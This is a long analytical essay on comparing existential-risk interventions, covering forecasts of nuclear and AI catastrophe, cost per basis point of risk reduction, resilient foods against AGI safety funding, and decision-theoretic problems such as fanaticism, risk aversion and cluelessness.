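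*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) adjusts this range to account for 47 years without such a war, which lowers the average from about 2 percent a year to about 0.8 percent. Sandberg's own estimate, which uses only the 77 years since 1945, is 0.7 percent.

The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because both rely on the same decades without a war. The starting assumption also matters. Someone who starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely should put the annual risk at 1.3 percent after 77 years without a war. The fault tree also covers only war by mistake, so it leaves out a deliberate first strike. But unlike a survey, a fault tree can be used to estimate effect sizes. If every route to war in it begins with a false alarm, halving the number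 of false alarms halves the risk.

AI has no comparable record, so most estimates come from asking people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasters gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

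| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is roughly 30 percent.

The same institute ran the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, and published the results in 2023. In that tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The 2026 panel consists of different people answering a conditional question, so comparing the two sets of figures is a poor way to tell whether opinion has changed.

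Suppose a treaty made rapid progress 5 percentage points less likely and slow progress 5 points more likely. Taking the table's medians at face value, it would lower the risk by 2100 by 0.4 points, or 40 basis points. But the experts were not forecasting the effect of a treaty. They may have pictured a slow world as one where advanced AI turned out to be hard to build. If a treaty slowed progress, advanced AI might still be easy to build, and any country that left the treaty could build it. The experts' written reasons give some support to the idea that slower progress would itself lower the risk, since optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Even so, the 40 basis points would include many catastrophes that were not existential, since one that kills a tenth of humanity need not be.

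Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 in time to use them, so the panel's forecasts of smaller events are a better check on its judgment. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the public 35. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. A bad record on these questions would be a reason to give a forecaster's extinction estimates less weight, though a good record wouldn't prove those estimates right.

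Surveys can also ask people to compare the risk with their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for its report *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of these, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or exceeded the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That result doesn't settle whether the United States should slow down, because the answer depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk, and a rival might take the lead.

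### What a basis point costs

In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants tried to estimate how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The questioner meant a fall from 3 percent to 2.99 percent over the next hundred years, counting permanent dictatorships as well as extinction. One participant replied that the original wording covered the whole future of humanity. The two readings differ greatly for a funder who expects later centuries to be dangerous too.

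What a funder should pay for a basis point of risk reduction can also differ from what the reduction is worth. One participant thought a $100 trillion plan guaranteed to end AI risk would be worth researching but not worth the group's own money. If the risk is Ord's 10 percent, the plan costs $100 billion per basis point. A government that values American lives in the usual way would value each basis point at about $360 billion, far more than the plan's price. But a foundation with $1 billion should turn down that price if it can buy a basis point elsewhere for $500 million.

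The money available therefore helps set the limit. Suppose a group of funders has $20 billion and thinks the total risk is 20 percent, or 2,000 basis points. At $10 million per basis point, they would have exactly enough money to eliminate the risk, so they should accept any offer at that price. As the cheap opportunities run out, they will have to pay more, and how much more depends on effect sizes that nobody has measured.

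Rethink Priorities handled this uncertainty by inventing twelve versions of a $100 million project. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm it does if it backfires, and how much risk it removes if it succeeds. The report, by Laura Duffy, grades the versions by how many favourable assumptions each one makes. In basis points per billion dollars, they compare with earlier estimates as follows:

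| Estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health programme, conference survey | 0.0002 to 0.008 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious and preferred effects | 0.025 and 0.125 |
| Rethink Priorities, "extremely plausible and conservative" | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Rethink Priorities, "plausible but less conservative" | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Rethink Priorities, "possible yet not conservative" | 3.2 to 7.2 |
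| Rethink Priorities, "implausible" | 55 to 567 |

(Shulman and Thornley's figures are for global catastrophes, which need not be existential.)

Even the most conservative of Duffy's projects removes more risk per dollar than Shulman and Thornley's package. This may be partly because a foundation can choose the best $100 million of work, while a government that spends $400 billion also has to fund a lot of less effective work. Duffy assumes no diminishing returns when she scales her projects up to a billion dollars.

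A project's expected value depends as much on its reliability as on the size of its effect if it succeeds. Two of the projects each remove between 1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion if they succeed. The first has a 20 percent chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 45 percent chance of making things worse. The second has a 90 percent chance of having an effect and, if it has one, a 10 percent chance of making things worse. The first removes 0.3 basis points in expectation and the second removes 3.2. A third project removes 50 to 150 basis points if it succeeds, but it is as unreliable as the first, so its expected reduction is 6.9 basis points.

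Counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, Duffy finds that work on existential risk is about ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it removes 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. On her figures the two are about equal at 0.2, so the most conservative project is slightly worse than the nets. She doesn't treat a gap of less than ten times as a real difference, which is sensible with inputs this rough. (The order changes for funders who are averse to risk.)

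### Food without sunlight against AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether planning and research on resilient foods would do more for the long-term future than research on AGI safety. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for years, and the world stores only about half a year of food. Resilient foods are those that people could still produce under these conditions, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

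One version of the model takes its main inputs from a survey, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. In the survey version, nuclear war has a probability of about 0.6 percent a year and the preparations stay useful for about 20 years, so the chance of war during that time is 12 percent. The respondents thought that such a war would destroy 42 percent of humanity's long-term potential on average, and that spending about $100 million beforehand would prevent 30 percent of that loss.

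The AI side builds up the effect in steps. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on AGI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes. The first extra researcher does 1.4 times as much as the average one added, and eventually brings the total number of newcomers to 2.3. One researcher therefore averts about 0.02 percent of the risk, at a cost of $6 million over a career. Using only the averages, the two sides look like this:

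| | Resilient foods | AGI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the future's value without the spending | 5% | 5% |
| Share of that loss that $100 million prevents | 30% | 0.3% |
| Gain | 1.5 points | 0.02 points |

The levels of risk are almost the same, so the whole difference comes from the effect sizes. (The survey version also counts smaller shocks that cut harvests by about 10 percent, which make resilient foods look better still.)

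The published results come from a simulation, because nearly every input has a wide range. The computer draws a value for each input, calculates which strategy wins, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. Each cell below gives the ratio of the two average cost-effectivenesses, followed by the confidence that resilient foods are the better buy:

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
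|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

The ratios fall because Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to what people have already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly into this work. The researchers trust the percentages more than the ratios, which a few extreme draws can change a lot.

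The reliability of the 84 percent figure depends on the ranges used to calculate it. For the survey, ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on resilient foods, wrote to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were co-authors of the paper. The survey's wording also assumed that preparation would help and that war would harm the future. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge all of this and point out that Sandberg's inputs lead to the same conclusion. But Sandberg disagreed sharply with the respondents on some questions. On average, they thought a 10 percent fall in harvests would reduce humanity's potential by 13 percent, while he thought it would reduce it by 0.03 percent.

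The two effect sizes were also estimated differently. The respondents gave a single figure for what $100 million would achieve against famine, while the AI figure came from multiplying several cautious estimates. If someone had asked the same eight people what share of AI risk $100 million would remove, they might well have said more than 0.3 percent. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that the biases in the two halves of the model won't cancel, because the halves have different structures.

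To test the result, they left the AI inputs unchanged and moved the inputs for resilient foods to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety became the better use of money. For the next dollar, this took three changes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. The result for the 100-millionth dollar is much easier to reverse. In the survey version, the two are equally good if preparation prevents 5 percent of the loss instead of 30 percent.

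AGI could also shorten the useful life of the preparations, either by destroying humanity or by supplying better ways to survive a famine. Sandberg's version assumes that they stay useful for about 75 years. If AGI made them obsolete in five years, they would lose roughly nine tenths of their value, and the 100-millionth dollar would do more good if spent on AGI safety.

The survey version's 1.5 percentage points for $100 million equals about 1,500 basis points per billion dollars, far above the 567 for the most extreme project that Duffy calls implausible. Resilient foods could be an exception because so few people had worked on them, but a figure that high needs better support than eight survey replies. The same four researchers also compared AGI safety with planning for a loss of electricity and industry. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*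 (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the planning a 50 to 88 percent chance of being the better use of an average dollar out of $40 million.

### A model that changes its mind

Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model that compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 samples, with chance determining whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires in each one. When Rethink Priorities included a long future in the model, the expected value of reducing existential risk came out positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of samples.

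For example, suppose a project prevents extinction in six cases out of a million and causes it in four, so it is clearly worth having. On average, 150,000 of the model's samples will include about one extinction prevented and fewer than one caused. The resulting estimate will show a benefit about 41 percent of the time, no effect 36 percent, and harm 23 percent. Ten million samples would nearly always give the right sign, and anyone who knows both probabilities can subtract one from the other instead of sampling.

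More computing power can't fix the model's other problem, which is that most of the expected value comes from extreme values of a few inputs, above all how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Setting the upper limit for the speed of expansion a little higher can change the answer enormously, and there is hardly any evidence about where that limit should be. The model also draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would expand fastest, the expected value could become hugely negative.

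By default the model stops counting after a thousand years, which avoids much of this but leaves out most of what longtermists care about. It can't represent better institutions, so it couldn't compare the foundation's disease-detection network with its reform. Rethink Priorities recommends using the model to learn how inputs affect results, not to settle which cause is best.

### Ranking without numbers

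Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four pathways for AI without giving any probabilities. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. In the first pathway, countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere and eventually halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. The third leaves companies largely alone, as now. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate each pathway on four risks:

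| Pathway | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Ratings like these can sometimes settle a comparison. The halt is at least as good as every other pathway on all four risks, so it comes first however one weighs them. The threat of sabotage ranks above the national project for the same reason. But light-touch regulation carries a higher risk of misuse than the threat of sabotage and a lower risk of war, so choosing between those two requires some idea of how likely and how bad misuse and war are.

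The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and people who think alignment is easier would rate loss of control differently. The table also leaves out dangers that continue during a halt, such as engineered pandemics that don't involve AI. It describes what each pathway would be like if it happened, not the effect of working towards it.

Suppose the total risk is 10 percent under a halt, 40 percent under light-touch regulation and 45 percent under a national project. A campaign that shifts one percentage point of probability from light-touch regulation to a halt lowers the total risk by 0.3 percentage points. If the campaign also persuades officials that AI is a decisive weapon, and so shifts another six points from light-touch regulation to a national project, it raises the risk by the same amount and the two effects cancel. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the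 drawbacks of a halt, but a funder needs to know how difficult it would be.

### Why the winner disappoints

A funder who picks the strategy with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because picking the highest selects partly for value and partly for errors that happened to be upward. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten strategies are each worth 1 unit, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest estimate will average about 2.5 units.

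The remedy is to move each estimate towards what such strategies are usually worth, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. If m is the usual value, the corrected estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose strategies are usually worth 1, with a standard deviation of 2. A careful estimate of 5, with an error of 1, has a w of 0.8 and falls to 4.2. A rough estimate of 12, with an error of 6, has a w of 0.1 and falls to 2.1. The strategy that looked less than half as good is now twice as good.

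Estimates of existential risk are wrong by factors rather than fixed amounts, so it makes more sense to correct their logarithms. The averages in the resilient foods model imply about 1,500 basis points per billion dollars for food and about 17 for AGI safety. Suppose a funder expects ordinary projects to remove about 1 basis point per billion, and thinks that true values typically vary by a factor of ten and that estimates are typically wrong by the same factor. She should lower the two estimates to about 39 and 4, which reduces food's advantage from a factor of about 90 to about 9. If she thinks the food estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 100, she should lower it to about 4 as well, which makes the two options nearly equal.

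Her starting expectation is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks neglected fields often contain exceptional opportunities should correct the food estimate by less. But a funder who makes no correction in effect treats the eight replies as no more likely to be wrong than any other evidence.

### When to pay for a better estimate

A funder can try to improve a rough estimate instead of discounting it. Suppose one strategy is sure to be worth 5, and another has an even chance of being worth 0 or 12. The second has an expected value of 6, so the funder should choose it. If she could learn the second strategy's value before choosing, she would get 12 half of the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 8.5. The information is therefore worth 2.5, the difference between 8.5 and 6.

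A study that gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time is worth 1.3. If it is right less than 58 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because she should choose the second strategy whatever it finds. Information is also worth less when one option is clearly better. If the sure strategy were worth 1 instead of 5, even a study that was always right would be worth only 0.5.

This helps to decide which input to study. In the survey version of the resilient foods model, resilient foods are ahead by a factor of six at the 100-millionth dollar, so the choice wouldn't change if the annual risk of nuclear war turned out to be half as high as expected, but it would change if preparation turned out to prevent 3 percent of the loss instead of 30. Another survey about the chance of war would be of little use here, while evidence about how quickly factories could start making food might be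 decisive. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the first dollars look so valuable partly because they help to show whether more money is justified.

Some of that work is ordinary engineering. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that in the worst case, industry might be able to replace farming before the food ran out, but this is far from certain. Technologies already in wide use would be quicker to expand. The paper leaves open, among other questions, how little equipment small-scale production needs and what happens to people who live on industrially produced food for a long time.

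Researchers can answer questions like these by running trials. A pilot plant for a new process usually costs between $1 million and $20 million. Suppose one costs $10 million of a $100 million budget, and the choice is like the one between the sure 5 and the gamble. The pilot is then worth building if it gives the right answer at least 70 percent of the time.

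## Tiny probabilities, risk aversion and unknown effects

A pilot plant can improve the estimates in a comparison, but no experiment can show that multiplying values by probabilities is the right way to use them. This method gives strange answers when the probability is tiny and the value at stake is vast.

Suppose the foundation's disease-detection network raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and survival means 10^16 future lives, as in Bostrom's Earth-bound example. The network is then worth 10^14 lives in expectation. Bostrom also gives a figure of 10^52 lives for a larger future, and a rival project has one chance in 10^30 of securing it. That project is worth 10^22 lives in expectation, a hundred million times as much as the network, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) uses a probability of this size to explain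 why even hardened utilitarians may find expected value troubling.

A defender of the network could reply that the network also makes the vast future slightly more likely. But then the ranking depends on which project increases the probability of that future more, even though hardly anyone expects it.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) gives a purer case, Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or give it to research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run happy minds for ever. The research has the higher expected value even if the donation has only one chance in 10^100 of making this happen.

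Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough that the small chance of winning it is better than the sure benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes the corresponding claim about harm, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

The same thing can happen with ordinary hazards. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about a third as likely, so attacks ten times deadlier add more than three times as much to expected deaths. Going from a thousand deaths to a billion multiplies the contribution by about 1,400. The rarest attacks therefore dominate the total, which would be infinite without an upper limit on the death toll. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for climate change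 in 2009. If the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough, and losses grow without limit as people approach destitution, the expected loss has no limit, so the answer depends on where the analyst caps the damage.

### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives to a theory with these results are also hard to accept. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent.

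Every trade looks excellent. But after 693 trades the ticket is more likely to fail than to work, and after 50,000 it has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- Refuse one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
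- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Betterness is then no longer transitive, and it becomes hard to rank anything.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to argue against timidity, which may seem the obvious choice because people can stop trading. Someone has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Now suppose a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred the mechanism fails and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. Next, a win saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After a thousand such steps, a failure saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives. Someone who holds the timid view must deny that at least one step is an improvement, although with a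 winning ticket, each step almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

The usual reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit. Suppose one coin toss brings 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second brings 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already close to the limit, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

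Wilkinson adds a dilemma. Suppose no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If some prize at those odds is better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 reverses the ranking, though the two choices have the same structure. If no prize is, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

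He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. He concludes that people should accept fanaticism.

But recklessness has serious problems too. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, however, so someone who held the gamble would swap any prize they won for a fresh gamble, even though the two gambles were equally good before the first was resolved. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face this kind of problem whether or not they use expected value. Given some weak assumptions,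 reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. A reckless funder would then ignore what a strategy does for the next billion years and consider only whether it might produce an infinite benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who handle doubt about moral theories by averaging over them in the usual expected-value way must act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence at all.

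The probabilities in these arguments are given, but real funders have to estimate them. Nobody can tell one chance in 10^30 from one in 10^40, and the correction for the optimiser's curse shrinks such rough estimates the most. This is a good practical reason to distrust a proposal like the rival project, but it leaves open what to do if the tiny probability is right.

### Ignoring small probabilities

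The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it recently. As Wilkinson describes Monton's argument, maximising expected value works well for people who face a gamble many times, but each of us has only one short life, so someone who takes a one-in-a-billion gamble will almost certainly die without winning. Wilkinson grants that this has force when people choose for themselves, but how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and gambles that hardly ever succeed for one person can succeed for the group.

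Suppose the cut-off is one in a billion, and a thousand funders each make a grant that cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. Each grant falls below the cut-off, so it counts for nothing. Together they cut the risk by one in ten million, a hundred times the cut-off. Even if only the eight billion people alive today matter, that saves 800 lives in expectation. The same grants would count if a single funder made them all.

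Realistic grants can fall this close to the cut-off. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest survey estimate, spending $1 million on their health programme lowers the probability of extinction by about eight in ten billion. Applying this cut-off would give a $1 million grant no value, but a $2 million grant its full expected value.

These problems arise when the funder compares the cut-off with the chance that her grant makes a difference. She could compare it with the probability of each outcome instead. If extinction has a 20 percent chance without the grant and almost exactly 20 percent with it, both probabilities are far above the cut-off, so the small difference between them still counts. She would still ignore Dyson's Wager, because endless happy minds are extremely unlikely whatever the donor does. This version is much more reasonable for comparing strategies against existential risk.

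The rule of ignoring tiny probabilities also has a technical flaw, because every outcome becomes unlikely if one describes it in enough detail. "Humanity survives" may have a probability of 80 percent, but each exact way of surviving has a probability close to zero, and a funder can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. Even so, near the cut-off, a slightly higher chance of creating one life beats a slightly lower chance of creating 10^80. And with a cut-off at 0.00001, an enormous prize with a probability of 0.000011 can still beat any sure benefit.

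A cut-off can also lead people into bad trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money-pump argument as an attempt to show that people who break some rule of rationality could be led to pay for something they already had, even if they foresaw every choice. For example, a funder might hold an option on a project that can go ahead only if a coin lands heads. If it does, the project has a 1.5-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Before the toss the chance is 0.75 in a billion, which she ignores, so she pays $1 to swap the option for a promise of $10 if the coin lands heads. When it does, the project's chance rises above her cut-off, and she gives up the $10 and another $1 to recover the option. She has paid $2 for what she had at the start, and on tails she would have paid $1 for nothing. She could avoid this by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, so a complete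 money pump would have to rule out that escape.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, agrees that something seems wrong with letting very small probabilities of huge payoffs dictate what people do. But in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she argues that people who discount small probabilities to zero should still be longtermists. This is plausible for extinction, because the risks that governments and large foundations could reduce are far above any seriously proposed cut-off. It is less plausible for a strategy whose value comes mainly from a small chance that humanity fills the galaxy.

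### When one option dominates

Tarsney's alternative relies on stochastic dominance and needs no cut-off. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In an example from Wilkinson, one lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Another pays 2, 1 or nothing, with probability 1/3 each. The second dominates the first because it has a better chance of paying at least 1 (2/3 against 1/2) and of paying 2 (1/3 against 0). Almost everyone would agree that people should avoid dominated options.

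The rule seems too weak to be useful when applied only to the effects of each option. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number of people doesn't dominate saving one person for certain, because the sure option is more likely to save at least one. But a funder who cares about total value is comparing two totals that include the value already in the world, and she doesn't know how much good exists elsewhere in the universe.

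Let B be this unknown background value. The safe option adds v to it, and the risky one adds V with probability ε. The risky option is at least as likely to reach every level u if, for every u,

P(u − v ≤ B < u) ≤ ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u).

The left side is the chance that the safe option lifts the total past u when the total would otherwise have fallen short. The right side is the same chance for the risky option. If B could lie almost anywhere, these chances are roughly proportional to v and εV, so the rule ranks the options as expected value does.

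The rule also sets a limit. The last probability in the formula can't exceed 1, so the risky option can dominate only if no stretch of length v has more than an ε chance of containing B. The uncertainty about the background must therefore be spread over at least v/ε. With an ε of one in a billion and one life as the sure alternative, that is a billion lives' worth of value. With one chance in 10^30, it is 10^30 lives' worth. (The probabilities must also fall slowly towards the extremes, and the prize must be large enough.)

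At Tarsney's figure of about $3,000 a life, the $1 million grant could save some 330 people through vitamin A supplements. An eight-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction dominates this only if the background is uncertain by at least 400 billion lives, about fifty times the present population. Someone who has no idea how many planets have life on them could easily be that uncertain. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that reasonable people are uncertain enough for the rule to apply in many cases where the probability is at least one in a billion, and probably in some where it is much lower.

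Beyond the limit, neither option dominates and people may choose either. That seems right for Dyson's Wager, where giving the money to malaria prevention is surely permissible. But the limit exists only for people who care about the total value in the world. A health ministry that counts only its own citizens has little background uncertainty, so the rule would seldom require it to take a long shot.

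Wilkinson raises a further difficulty, the Indology Objection. Suppose a funder is uncertain how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and this background uncertainty is wide enough that the risky option dominates. She also knows that if archaeologists discovered the exact answer, whatever it was, she would no longer think the risky option better. It seems absurd for her to think it better now. Tarsney accepts that it looks implausible for background uncertainty to affect what people should do, but defends the idea. Fanatics can't rely too heavily on the objection either, because someone holding a St Petersburg gamble also knows that she will want to swap it whatever it pays.

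### Two kinds of risk aversion

Many people reject expected value for the more ordinary reason that they prefer a safe result to a gamble with a slightly higher average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory is one way to model this preference. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25 percent.

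Squaring probabilities doesn't prevent fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, it turns one in a million into one in a trillion, and a large enough prize makes up for that. The effect of squaring on ordinary comparisons depends on what the funder wants to avoid.

People who are averse to bad outcomes for the world should give more weight to preventing extinction if it is the worst thing that could happen. But the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used Buchak's theory to argue that risk aversion can make longtermists favour extinction, because a long future might contain vast suffering.

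Suppose nine in ten surviving futures are worth 100 and the tenth is a hell worth −800, while extinction is worth 0. A surviving future is worth 10 on average, so the disease-detection network, which raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent, adds 0.1. With r(p) = p², the world's score without the network is

−800 + 0.92² × 800 + 0.72² × 100 = −71.04,

because there is a 92 percent chance of avoiding hell and a 72 percent chance of a good future. With the network the score falls to −71.21, so a risk-averse funder should reject it.

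Under expected value, survival is worth having unless the hell is more than nine times as bad as a good future is good. With r(p) = p², the network is harmful if the hell is more than about seven times as bad, which is a modest change. The threshold falls much further for a pessimist. If humanity has only a 20 percent chance of survival, raising it by one percentage point is harmful once the hell is about 1.7 times as bad, because the good future is then unlikely and squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally the most. On this rule, the people most worried about extinction could have the weakest reason to prevent it. That counts against applying such strong risk aversion to the fate of the world, though a funder who thinks terrible futures are fairly likely can't ignore Pettigrew's argument.

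Other people are averse to making no difference and want to know that their own money did some good. In the previous example, a project prevents extinction in six cases out of a million and causes it in four. Even a slight aversion, r(p) = p^1.1, reduces the weight of the good cases to 1.8 in a million and raises that of the bad ones to 4.4, so the project looks harmful. If it prevents extinction in nine cases and causes it in one, the weights are 2.8 and 1.1 and it still looks good, but with r(p) = p^1.2 it looks harmful.

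In her study for Rethink Priorities, Duffy found much the same pattern when she compared her twelve invented projects with malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two projects for farmed shrimp. Without risk aversion, the nets give about 19 healthy years of life per $1,000. The nine existential-risk projects that she does not call implausible give between 13 and 844, counting only the next few generations. The hen campaigns give 73 or 1,132, depending on how much welfare a hen can have compared with a human, so this moral judgment can put them near the bottom of that range or above it.

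She then measured the difference a project makes either by whether it prevents a catastrophe or by how much it lowers the probability of one.

| Projects | Averse to preventing no catastrophe | Averse to not lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five with a 90% chance of an effect, which is 90% likely to be good | Still worthwhile at low and some moderate levels of aversion | Keep a high value |
| Three with a 90% chance of an effect, which is 55% likely to be good | Worse than nothing at slight aversion | Worthwhile, but none is ten times as good as the nets |
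| Four with a 20% chance of an effect, which is 55% likely to be good | Worse than nothing at slight aversion | Lose value at low aversion and are usually worse than nothing at higher levels |

Even among the reliable projects, few remained ten times as good as the nets. When she tested aversion to bad states of the world instead, the existential-risk projects improved relative to the others, but not enough to change her main conclusions. She did not include futures worse than extinction, so her result doesn't conflict with Pettigrew's.

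A funder who is averse to risk should therefore ask how likely a project is to backfire before asking how much it could achieve. Spreading money over many projects also helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. But humanity would probably have survived anyway, in which case none of the projects prevented a catastrophe, and spreading the money doesn't change that. Someone who can't accept this will find it hard to support any work against unlikely disasters, including fire brigades in towns that rarely have fires.

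### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these rules need probabilities, and Tarsney assumes that people can state them precisely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an action's effects. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a few drivers, change which children they have and so alter all of later history. But we have no more reason to expect the result to be worse than better, so these effects cancel in expectation. Greaves thinks the harder cases are those where we have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

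The disease-detection network could be such a case. It might stop a pandemic early, but it might also publish genetic data that helps someone build a pathogen, or reassure governments so much that they cut their vaccine budgets. An adviser estimating the net effect may be able to defend a range of probabilities but no single number within it.

A range can leave two strategies unranked. Suppose the network is worth 1 unit for certain, while the institutional reform is worth 1.6 if it lasts and nothing if it doesn't. The evidence supports any probability between 40 and 80 percent that it will last:

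| Probability that the reform lasts | Reform | Network | Network with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1 | 1.1 |

The network is better at 40 percent and the reform is better at 80 percent, so neither is better across the whole range. They aren't equally good either. If they were, the small bonus would make the network better, but the reform is still better at 80 percent even with the bonus added. The network needs a bonus of more than 0.28 to be better across the whole range.

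Strategies can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. A larger reform that is worth a tenth more whenever it lasts would be worth between 0.70 and 1.41, which overlaps with the original reform's 0.64 to 1.28, but it is better at every probability. Funders should therefore compare strategies at each probability in turn, since many disagreements about the future affect both strategies equally.

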